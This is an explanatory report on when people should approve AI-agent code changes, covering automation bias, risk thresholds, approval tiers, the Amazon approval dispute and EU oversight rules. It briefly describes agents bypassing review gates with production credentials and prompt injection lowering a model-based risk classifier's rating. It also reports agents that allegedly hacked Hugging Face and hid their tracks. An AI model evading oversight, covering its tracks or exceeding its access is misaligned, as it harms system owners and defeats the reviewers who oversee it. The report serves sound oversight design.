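# Human review thresholds and automation bias in approving AI-generated changes

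## How AI-generated changes are approved

Change approval means having a person or program accept a proposed software change before it takes effect. A change can be an edit to code, a command, a new configuration setting or a plan for rebuilding servers. Companies adopted the practice long before AI because one bad change to production, the live system that customers use, can take down a service or destroy data.

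AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, now write many code changes, and reviewers have not kept up. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, and that agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. An organisation in that position has to decide which changes a person must still approve before they run.

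### From request to production

Suppose an engineer at an online shop thinks nothing uses a column in the database table of customer orders any more, and asks an agent to remove it. The change must pass up to four approval gates before it reaches the live database. A person or program must accept it at each gate.

The agent may soon run into a permission prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse a single action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI controls its own agent, Codex, with a sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which sets when it must ask. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count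 from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and went ahead without approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. At that rate, even someone who answers every prompt sees only about 7% of the agent's actions, and whoever sets the sandbox's limits determines which ones.

For a larger task, the engineer can ask for a plan first. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a proposal without changing the source code. The engineer can send the plan back, approve it and check each edit by hand, or approve it and let the agent continue in auto mode, where a second model reviews its actions. When approving a plan, the engineer therefore also chooses how closely the later steps will be reviewed. Catching a mistaken assumption takes the least work at this stage, because no code has been written yet. For example, a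 colleague who reads in the shop's plan that nothing uses the column, but remembers a monthly tax report that does, can stop the work.

The agent then packages its edits as a pull request (Meta's word is "diff"), which other people read before someone merges it into the shared codebase. If a repository on the code-hosting service GitHub requires approvals, GitHub does not count approval from the engineer who asked its agent, Copilot, for the work, so another reviewer must approve it. By default, the automated workflows that test the code also do not run until a person clicks a button, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets.

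In 2026, GitHub gave administrators ways to relax two approval controls. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets those workflows run without a person's approval, for teams that want faster feedback and accept the risk. In September, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an approval from Copilot's code reviewer can count toward the number a pull request requires. Administrators must turn this feature on and can choose which file paths it covers. Any new edit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a human reviewer's.

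Merged code does not go live until it is deployed. On GitHub, a team can name up to six people or groups as required reviewers for a deployment. Only one of them has to approve, and an optional setting prevents whoever started the deployment from approving it. Adams and colleagues describe a typical change at Meta as going through peer review and automated tests, then a staged rollout that starts with a small part of the system. Engineers watch the logs afterwards and roll the change back if something breaks. The staged rollout and monitoring can limit the harm from a first failure but cannot prevent it.

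An agent with enough access can bypass parts of this sequence. If the shop's agent has the password to the production database, it can delete the column with one command, without going through the pull request or deployment gates. The permission prompt is then the only remaining check. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block some of these bypasses. Under them, the second model blocks production deployments and database migrations, merges of pull requests that no human has approved, and comments that trigger a deployment.

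### Review before, review after and auto-approval

All four gates are forms of review before an action. They can prevent harm altogether, and they make the work wait.

Developers can also review changes after the agent has made them. In Claude Code's acceptEdits mode, the agent edits files in its working directory without asking, and the developer reads the accumulated changes later. This is reasonable for edits because version control (software that stores successive versions of code) lets the developer restore the old text. But the mode also lets the agent run commands that delete files in that directory without asking, and later review can't restore a deleted file that has no other copy.

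Auto-approval lets a change proceed without a person's decision if it meets set criteria. The criterion may be a fixed rule, a score from a statistical model, or the decision of an automated reviewer, which is a model separate from the agent doing the work. Claude Code's auto mode combines rules with a reviewer. It applies the user's own rules first, then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

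People who auto-approve an agent's actions may still supervise it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code auto-approved everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. That works when the user can step in before the damage is done.

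### What makes an action high-impact

A high-impact action is one whose failure would be widespread, costly or hard to reverse. To judge an action's impact, a reviewer has to consider how far its effects would reach, whether they could be undone, and which data or service they would touch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates actions on these factors using a single scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on one's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

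The wording of a command often reveals little about its risk. Deleting the orders column in a test copy of the database is trivial, but the same command in production may permanently destroy records. Anthropic makes the same point about uploading code, which can be routine if the destination is private or a leak if it is public. A reviewer cannot judge a command's risk without knowing where it will run.

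In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. This figure is rough because Claude classified each action separately, without seeing the system around it. At that rate, the sample would contain about 8,000 irreversible actions scattered among nearly a million others.

Impact also differs from likelihood of failure. Meta's Diff Risk Score, for example, estimates how likely a code change is to cause an incident, but a change that is very unlikely to fail can still be ruinous if it does. An organisation that sorts changes into risk classes, such as low, medium and high, has to decide how much weight to give likelihood and impact.

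### Automation bias, habituation and justified trust

Human review is only as good as the reviewer's attention, and psychologists were studying how automation affects attention decades before coding agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on simulated flight tasks, distinguishes two errors caused by this bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite contradictory information.

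Skitka's first experiment tested for both kinds of error. A monitoring aid announced events on a screen and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for six more. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right, so they could have responded correctly every time by checking the instruments.

At the shop, an omission error would occur if an automated reviewer raised no concerns about the pull request and the human reviewer, reassured, never searched for other uses of the column. A commission error would occur if the agent wrote that the column was safe to delete and the reviewer approved the change even though a search result on the same page listed the tax report. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency,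 a closely related lapse in monitoring, affects experts as well as novices when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure it.

Habituation, or approval fatigue, is a decline in attention to a recurring request that is nearly always harmless. Even a developer who distrusts the agent can start approving requests without reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, and suspects that many of the approvals are reflexive. The contrast suggests habituation, but the 97% alone is weak evidence, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of prompts were harmless. Showing fewer prompts may reduce habituation, but it will not help a reviewer who believes a persuasive but mistaken summary.

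Relying on a machine is often sensible. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that trust can be specific to particular functions, so a reviewer might reasonably glance at an agent's formatting changes but read its database changes line by line. A quick approval looks the same whether it comes from calibrated trust, automation bias or habituation, and telling them apart requires knowing how many of the approved changes were bad.

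### Routing rate and detection rate

A person can stop a harmful change only if it reaches that person and the person then recognises it. This gives a simple formula:

share of harmful changes stopped by people = routing rate × detection rate

The routing rate is the share of harmful changes sent to a human reviewer, and the detection rate is the share of those that the reviewer stops. If 60 of 100 harmful changes reach a reviewer and the reviewer stops 30 of them, the routing rate is 60% and the detection rate is 50%, so review stops 60% × 50% = 30% of all harmful changes.

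Suppose a hypothetical company's agents produce 10,000 changes a month, 100 of them harmful, and its reviewers have 500 hours to check them. The reviewers can spend three minutes on every change, or 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 with the highest risk scores.

| | Every change, reviewed badly | Few changes, reviewed well | Few changes, badly chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
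| Routing rate | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 15% | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful changes stopped | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Harmful changes a reviewer approved | 85 | 30 | 10 |
| Harmful changes no person saw | 0 | 40 | 80 |

Selective review stops twice as many harmful changes as universal review if the score is good, and fewer if it is poor. The two approaches stop the same number when the score sends 30% of harmful changes to reviewers (15 divided by 50), which is three times the share that picking a tenth of all changes at random would send. Two of the invented rates have rough counterparts in practice. Paid testers in an Anthropic study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Adams and colleagues give catching 60% of incident-causing changes as an example of what Meta's score can do when it flags a tenth of all changes. The assumption that reviewers stop 50% of the harmful changes they are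 sent has no such support. It depends on reviewers looking much harder when they have ten times as long for each change.

The two rates also affect each other. If a company lowers its review threshold (the risk class or score above which a person must review a change), reviewers receive more harmful changes but also many more harmless ones, and the extra volume may lower the detection rate. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so the 40 changes that no person saw could all be spelling mistakes or could include the one that lost the orders data. It counts only the changes that people stop, though tests and automated reviewers may catch some of the rest.

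### Four positions

Companies and researchers have settled on different answers, which come down to four:

- People should approve every consequential change, as under the rule described in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on Financial Times reporting and has junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon obtain a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes.
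- People should review only changes above a risk threshold, so that scarce attention goes where judgment matters most, which is the reasoning of Adams and colleagues at Meta.
- A second AI model should review the agent's actions in place of the user, as Trębacz and colleagues propose for Codex.
- Teams should let most changes through and limit the damage, because with fast agents "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", in the words of Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, an account of an internal OpenAI product built entirely by agents.

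An organisation can use more than one of these approaches at once. Anthropic, for example, made a second model the default reviewer but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production themselves.

The disagreement is largely about facts. Do reviewers catch bad changes when they look, and do they still catch them after a hundred harmless requests? Can a score or a second model identify the harmful changes, including the rare severe ones? How much of the damage can anyone undo? The shop's column raises a further difficulty, because if the engineer, the agent and the reviewer all start out believing that nothing uses the column, it is unclear who or what would classify the deletion as anything but low-risk.

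## The case for human approval of every consequential change

Defenders of universal approval argue that human reviewers can supply context missing from a pull request. The pull request that deletes the shop's orders column shows which lines will change and which tests passed, but not that the monthly tax report depends on the column or that an auditor has asked the company to keep the records. A colleague may know both. Test suites and risk scores also don't examine why a change is being made, whereas a colleague can ask the engineer and learn that the aim is to save storage, which moving the old rows to an archive would achieve with less risk.

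The person who approves a change also answers for it. A company can ask that person to explain the decision to a customer or a regulator, and defenders of human approval expect people to read a change more carefully when their names are on it. However, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. Accountability therefore improves review only if the reviewer has enough time and information to judge the change, and the authority to refuse it.

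The remaining argument is that requiring human approval limits the agent's power. If the agent can propose a change but only a person can release it, the agent cannot do serious damage alone. The person can block a harmful change whatever caused it, such as a misread task or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, provided that they recognise the problem.

The case for human approval depends heavily on which changes count as consequential. In Anthropic's sample of agent actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share of the hypothetical company's 10,000 monthly changes were irreversible, reviewing each of those 80 changes for half an hour would take 40 of the reviewers' 500 hours. The reviewers would easily have time to check every irreversible change carefully, but identifying those changes would be harder.

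### Peer sign-off, separation of duties and change boards

Accountants worked out why powers should be split between people long before software teams did. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, use the example of a company buying goods. One person authorises the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorises the payment. An employee who invents a supplier cannot get paid without help from the others. Clark and Wilson apply the principle to computers with a rule that whoever creates or certifies a transaction procedure may not also execute it.

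Financial regulation brought this separation of duties into software. Auditors examining a company's financial controls under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 commonly check whether a developer can put code into production alone. When a company reviews custom software by hand before release, PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires someone other than the author to review the code and management to approve it.

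Separation of duties works less well against mistakes than against fraud, because two employees have to conspire to get around it dishonestly but can make the same mistake without coordinating. A second approval therefore protects against mistakes to the extent that the second person looks at something different. Suppose an engineer misses 10% of the harmful errors in an agent's work, and a colleague who checks independently misses 10% of those. Then 1% of the errors survive. If the colleague instead relies on the same search results and the same summary from the agent, the colleague will tend to miss the same errors as the engineer, and the surviving share rises towards 10%.

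Agents also make it less obvious who counts as the second person. An engineer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it has reviewed work they did not write, yet only one human has been involved. GitHub does not count that engineer's approval toward the required number, in effect treating the requester as the author.

In ordinary peer sign-off, a colleague who works on the same code reads the change and accepts it, often within hours. A change advisory board is more formal. It comes from ITIL, a collection of IT management practices that began as a British government project in the 1980s. An engineer files a request describing the change, its risks, its timing and how to undo it. The board may include people from operations, security and the affected business units. It discusses the request, often at a weekly meeting, and advises a change manager, who decides. A board can notice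 problems that a single reviewer would not, such as two teams planning to work on the same database on the same night.

Even ITIL, the tradition that defenders of universal approval can point to, has never required every change to go to the board. Routine changes with a well-tested procedure, which ITIL calls standard changes, are authorised in advance, and emergency changes take a shorter route. The 2019 edition, ITIL 4, went further by letting organisations assign different approvers, including peers, to different kinds of change. Exempting some changes in this way depends on the assumption that people can tell in advance which ones are routine.

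### The Amazon dispute

In March 2026, Amazon appeared to have adopted a strict form of peer sign-off for AI-assisted work. The company had called engineers to a meeting after a run of outages on its shopping site. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote for the meeting. According to the newspaper, the note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off for any AI-assisted change. As The Decoder pointed out, Amazon had always had ordinary code review, so the new part would have been an approval requirement specifically for AI-generated code.

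Amazon disputed the account in a public statement. It said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the company said that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a narrower denial, in which Amazon said it was inaccurate that these engineers now need sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change. That wording would allow a rule covering some of those changes.

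Nobody has published evidence that the sign-off rule ever took effect. The Financial Times saw the briefing note, but managers can soften or drop a measure after it appears in a note. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts the newspaper's finding that an early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. This makes it plausible that other parts of the plan changed too.

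NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a separate measure at Amazon, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work before making a change, record the change in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised more durable safeguards, some rule-based and some using AI agents. Amazon had a reason to tighten the process, since its internal documents traced one of the outages to a production change made without formal documentation and approval.

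The reset is compatible with Amazon's denial because it depended on which system a change would touch, not on whether AI had helped write it. That is arguably the better rule. An engineer's own edit to the payment system can do more damage than an agent's edit to an internal dashboard, and under a rule about AI assistance, people would argue over how much help counts.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had already tightened approval after a separate incident. In February, responding to a Financial Times story about a December service interruption, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, denied that AI was the cause and said it had added safeguards including "mandatory peer review for production access". It is unclear from this wording whether a peer must approve each change or only the granting of access. If only access requires approval, an agent working under an engineer's approved access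 could make many changes after a single review.

### Article 14 and Microsoft's draft code

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category defined mainly by use, but this requirement differs from an approval gate. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

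None of this requires a person to approve each action in advance. Article 14 comes closest in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers double verification disproportionate.

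Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to deliver high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice alone does not cure complacency, so a warning is unlikely to cure it either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In change approval, the company using the agent controls much of that context, including how many changes each reviewer gets and how quickly they must answer.

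Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Annex III uses include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) states that Annex III systems that reach the EU market before December 2027 will have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

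Most coding agents will probably fall outside the article anyway. An agent that edits an online shop's database, for example, has none of the uses just mentioned. An agent that works on a power grid's control software is harder to classify, but the July amendment narrowed one of the ways such a system could qualify. According to Orrick, AI used solely for purposes such as performance, service efficiency or automation convenience no longer counts as a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

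Microsoft has drafted rules for its own AI models to keep them under human control. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters report, says the draft would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. A model would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, which addresses the worry that AI may go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. Microsoft opened the draft to public comment for six weeks in September. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and will guide model development from 2027.

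These commitments would support an approval gate but would not create one. A reviewer's refusal has little value if the agent looks for another route to the same result. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, illustrated the urgency of the matter by telling Reuters that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to cover their tracks. A model that accepts correction makes human refusals more effective, but it does not help the reviewer decide what to refuse. Because training does not guarantee behaviour, a company relying on approval would still want to withhold the production password from the agent.

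### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence against formal approval comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys software professionals about how their teams work. Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) set out its early results in *Accelerate*. The survey asked teams which of four approaches they used:

| Approach to approval | Association with software delivery performance |
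|---|---|
| An outside manager or board approves every production change | Lower |
| Only high-risk changes, such as database changes, need approval | None found |
| The team relies on peer review | Higher |
| The team has no approval process | Higher |

Forsgren, Humble and Kim then looked separately at speed and stability. Teams that needed outside approval released less often, took longer to get a change into production and took longer to restore service after a failure. Outside approval was not correlated with the change failure rate, the share of production changes that degrade a service and need fixing. On these figures, outside approval delayed changes without measurably reducing failures.

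DORA's 2019 report found that respondents whose organisations used heavyweight approval, meaning sign-off by an outside board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest performance group. The report again found no evidence that more formal approval went with fewer failed changes. One explanation it offered is that slow approval leads teams to release their work in larger batches, which are harder to check and do more damage when they fail.

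These results are correlations from surveys, and poor stability may cause companies to add approvals. Amazon added approvals in its reset because it had suffered outages, so a survey taken that month would have found heavy approval alongside poor stability even if the extra reviews were working. The failure rate also counts a brief slowdown and the permanent loss of customer records as one failed change each, so a board that prevented one disaster every few years could be well worth having without noticeably lowering the rate. The surveys date from before AI agents, when people wrote the changes and usually understood what they had written.

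The findings also count against review by boards more than review by peers. A board member who has never worked on the shop's database is unlikely to know about the tax report, but a teammate might. The case for human approval rests largely on that kind of knowledge, which is consistent with the good results for peer review. But teams with no approval process also did well, so it is hard to attribute those results to the review itself, and good teams may just be more likely to trust their members.

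DORA's 2023 report found that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher software delivery performance. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, and suggested larger batches as a cause. By 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with instability. Less stable delivery is a reason for more checking, but the benefits of fast review and small batches are a reason not to make changes wait for a weekly meeting. The AI estimates don't settle whether a person should have to approve AI-written changes, because they don't compare teams that require this approval with teams that don't.

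### Green's critique of oversight rules

DORA's findings suggest that some forms of approval are useless. Green (2022) goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, arguing that requiring human oversight can leave people worse off. Green examined 41 policies governing tools such as those that help officials judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Some of the policies restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed the official's freedom to overrule it, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require.

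The rule does harm because an agency that might have hesitated to adopt a faulty algorithm can now adopt it on the understanding that an official will catch the errors. The official doesn't catch them, so the rule has helped to justify using the tool. The rule also shifts responsibility from those who chose the algorithm to the official who failed to correct it. A software company could do the same by giving an agent access to production because "a human approves everything", when that human approves hundreds of requests a day.

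Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve that justification before the agency went ahead. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the human and keep the algorithm.

Others who accept much of this evidence think oversight can be repaired. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for institutions that expect overseers to fail, with measures such as collective decisions, limited terms and outside scrutiny of overseers. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. The shop's reviewer could lack any of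 these. For instance, the reviewer might have no way to see which reports use the column, or might care mainly about meeting a release date. Each failure has a different remedy, so frequent failures do not show that oversight is bound to fail.

Another response is that human reviewers do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, including slowing a process down, giving reasons for a decision and providing someone to hold accountable. On this view, an approval step might be worth keeping even if reviewers catch few errors. An engineer who knows that a colleague will ask questions may write a better request, and a delay gives other people time to object. These benefits are real, but they don't answer Green's main worry, because a company that keeps a reviewer for accountability cannot also cite that reviewer as its reason for believing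 that an agent is safe to connect to production.

Green's demand for evidence is easier to meet in software than in a courtroom, where nobody may ever learn whether the official's decision was right. A company can insert changes with known faults into the review queue, block them automatically from reaching production, and count how many the reviewers reject. It could then measure its reviewers' detection rate under their normal workload before giving an agent more access.

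## The case for reviewing only changes above a risk threshold

Supporters of a review threshold agree that a colleague may know about the tax report, but they object to spending that colleague's time on changes where such knowledge makes no difference. The software company Vercel reached this view about a codebase that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that the codebase received more than 400 pull requests each week, which took an average of 29 hours to merge. Reviewers approved over half of them without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

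Phamous and colleagues call this mandatory review "theater". Like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, silent approvals are weak evidence of inattention, but the argument for a threshold holds even if reviewers are diligent. It rests on what a review can be expected to save:

expected saving = chance of harm × detection rate × cost of the harm

Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's formatting edits causes a fault that takes an hour to repair, and reviewers would stop half of those. Each review then saves an average of 1.8 seconds of repair work. If a deletion from the production database is equally likely to go wrong but would take 2,000 hours to repair, each review saves an average of an hour. A ten-minute review is therefore worthwhile for the deletion but not for the formatting edit.

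Phamous and colleagues also distinguish alignment, which means agreeing on what to build and how, from verification, which means confirming that it works. They argue that most changes to a mature codebase need only verification, and that AI does this well. But it is hard to tell which changes those are. Removing the orders column seems to need only verification, but it also raises the question of whether the company is allowed to discard the records.

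### Standard, normal and emergency changes

IT departments sorted changes this way long before they had AI agents. In ITIL, standard changes are routine work, such as a monthly security patch, and are authorised in advance. An emergency change restores a failed service or prevents an imminent failure, so engineers can act on a quick approval and complete the formal record afterwards. Everything else is a normal change, which someone assesses and authorises individually. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* notes that Version 5 launched with ITIL 4's practice guides unchanged.

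Stanford University IT's *Change Types* requires a procedure to go through the normal process three to five times without problems before it gets standard status. The procedure then becomes a template in which engineers fill in only details such as server names and patch versions. UT Austin's *Change Management FAQ* requires the three most recent attempts to have succeeded, and it counts an attempt that overran its maintenance window as unsuccessful even if nothing broke.

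Three runs without a failure are weak evidence that a procedure is safe. A procedure that fails one time in five would still succeed three times in a row about half the time, and five times in a row about a third of the time. The board approving the template therefore has to understand why the procedure works, as well as how often it has worked.

A procedure can lose its standard status if it fails. Under VCU Technology Services' *Change Management System Process Guide*, the change board and change manager at Virginia Commonwealth University review any pre-approved change that fails and decide whether it stays on the list. In Micro Focus' *Standard Change (process ST 2.2)*, the change manager may modify the template or remove it. A procedure can also become unsafe without failing, because the systems around it change. Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Practical Guide* lists outdated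 procedures as a common pitfall, and UNC's *ITS Unit* standard requires the board to audit standard changes.

Agents don't fit this scheme well, because standard status belongs to a procedure that engineers repeat without deviation. An agent may write different commands each time it gets the same task, so ten successful clean-ups of old files may have been ten different procedures. One way round this, from AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud*, is for the company to certify the pipeline, the automated sequence of tests, deployment steps and rollback that every change must pass through. AWS argues that companies with such pipelines can treat many formerly normal changes as standard and give the remaining normal changes proper scrutiny.

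*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. The firms had classed nearly 68,000 as major, and 3.8% of those led to incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Human review of only the major changes would have covered 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents (19%) while examining less than 7% of the changes. That is nearly three times as many incidents as reviewing the same number of changes at random would have covered, but the rest would have been left to other safeguards. The figures may understate the value of the classification, because major changes had already received extra scrutiny and some of the worst may never have gone ahead.

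### Autonomous, notify and approve

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adapts the idea for AI agents by sorting their actions into three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions autonomously. It also takes medium-risk actions without waiting for approval, but an operator receives a notification. High-risk or irreversible actions require a person's explicit approval before the agent takes them.

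AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it uses, so that enforcement does not depend on the agent interpreting and remembering the rules correctly. Each approval request should include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. Of the three tiers, the notify tier is the least certain to prevent harm, since someone must read the notification while they can still intervene.

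AWS's guidance contains two thresholds. The baseline in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets only read-only actions proceed without approval. It requires one reviewer for even low-risk writes, and stricter approval for deletions, financial transactions and external communications. An agent correcting a typo in an internal wiki could act alone under the three-tier scheme but would need approval under this baseline.

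The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the automation company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The company's agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, including production deployments and security changes, even with an engineer's approval.

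### Where the criteria get their information

Most tiered policies use some mix of six criteria. Each depends on information from a person or a system, and that information can be wrong.

The type of action is the easiest to check, because the agent's request names a tool or command. But the name of a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script does. IMDA gives an example from CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, in which a developer approves a command that fetches documentation, and a later command looks similar but includes an extra instruction that writes a file. CodeBuddy can require fresh approval in such a case.

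Vercel uses a language model to classify pull requests by type of change, based on their code, title and description. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high-risk, while changes to styling, tests and documentation count as low-risk. The model labels 93% of data-integrity changes high-risk. Whatever the model's label, a person must review any pull request that touches 100 or more files or a protected part of the codebase. AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision on risk if its input includes the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could insert text there that causes the model to assign a lower risk class.

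The account name, server address or password in use usually shows which environment a change will affect. VCU Technology Services treats changes to non-production systems as having "zero risk" and exempts them from board approval. This exemption is reasonable only if the systems are truly separate. If the shop's test server still holds the password to the live database, an action labelled "test" can destroy real orders.

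The requester usually estimates how reversible a change is, based on a backup or a plan for undoing it. The backup may be incomplete, or nobody may have tried to restore it. Even a perfect restoration may not undo the consequences, and IMDA points to changes that create obligations to others, such as a contract or a sale. The shop could restore its orders column after a month, but the tax return it had filed without those figures would still be wrong.

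Engineers estimate a change's reach from an inventory of system dependencies or from a preview. AWS's CloudFormation, for instance, can show which resources a change would replace or delete before anyone runs it. Both methods cover only the connections that someone has recorded. If the finance team downloads the orders table into a spreadsheet every month, neither will show that dependency. Vercel's 100-file rule measures only the size of a change, so it can miss a single line that redirects every visitor to the wrong page.

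Information about data sensitivity usually comes from labels applied by the data's owners. These labels can miss sensitive information in unexpected places, such as a card number that a customer types into the delivery notes. IMDA adds that an agent with persistent memory can retain sensitive data between sessions. A harmless-looking message may therefore be risky because of something the agent read in an earlier session.

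The agent's stated confidence is the weakest of the six, and only the agent can supply it. An agent that failed to find the tax report will, for that reason, be confident that nothing uses the column. Dayos records a confidence score for each automated action so that a reviewer can audit a selection every two weeks, but it sets the tier by the type of request. A cautious company could let low confidence raise an action's class but never let high confidence lower it.

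How an organization combines the answers also matters. At VCU, requesters answer eleven questions, and the system adds up the points. A change that would take more than a day to undo, but scores as low as possible on the other ten questions, gets 24 points. This makes it "low risk", so it normally goes to a manager instead of the board. At Virginia Tech, the highest-risk factor sets the class, so the same change would count as high-risk. Both methods depend on requesters describing their changes fairly. Stanford University IT's *Change* guidance tells staff to answer the risk questions honestly and use the highest answer that applies.

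### Five actions under a written policy

Suppose the online shop adopts this policy for its agent:

1. A person must approve any action in production that deletes data, changes who can access data or would take more than an hour to undo.
2. The agent may take any other action that alters production, but must notify the engineer on duty.
3. The agent may do anything else on its own.

The first rule that fits decides the class, and if a fact is missing, the shop assumes the riskier answer.

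| Action | Deciding fact | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a test for the checkout page | The edit does not alter production | Autonomous |
| Restart a test server | The server is not in production | Autonomous |
| Cut the live checkout's time limit from 30 to 20 seconds | It alters production, but an engineer can undo it in a minute | Notify |
| Let the marketing team read customers' addresses | It changes who can access production data | Approve |
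| Delete a storage volume with no environment label | It may hold production data | Approve |

If the storage volume were labeled "test", the agent could delete it without telling anyone. The deletion would then be safe only if whoever applied the label had done so correctly.

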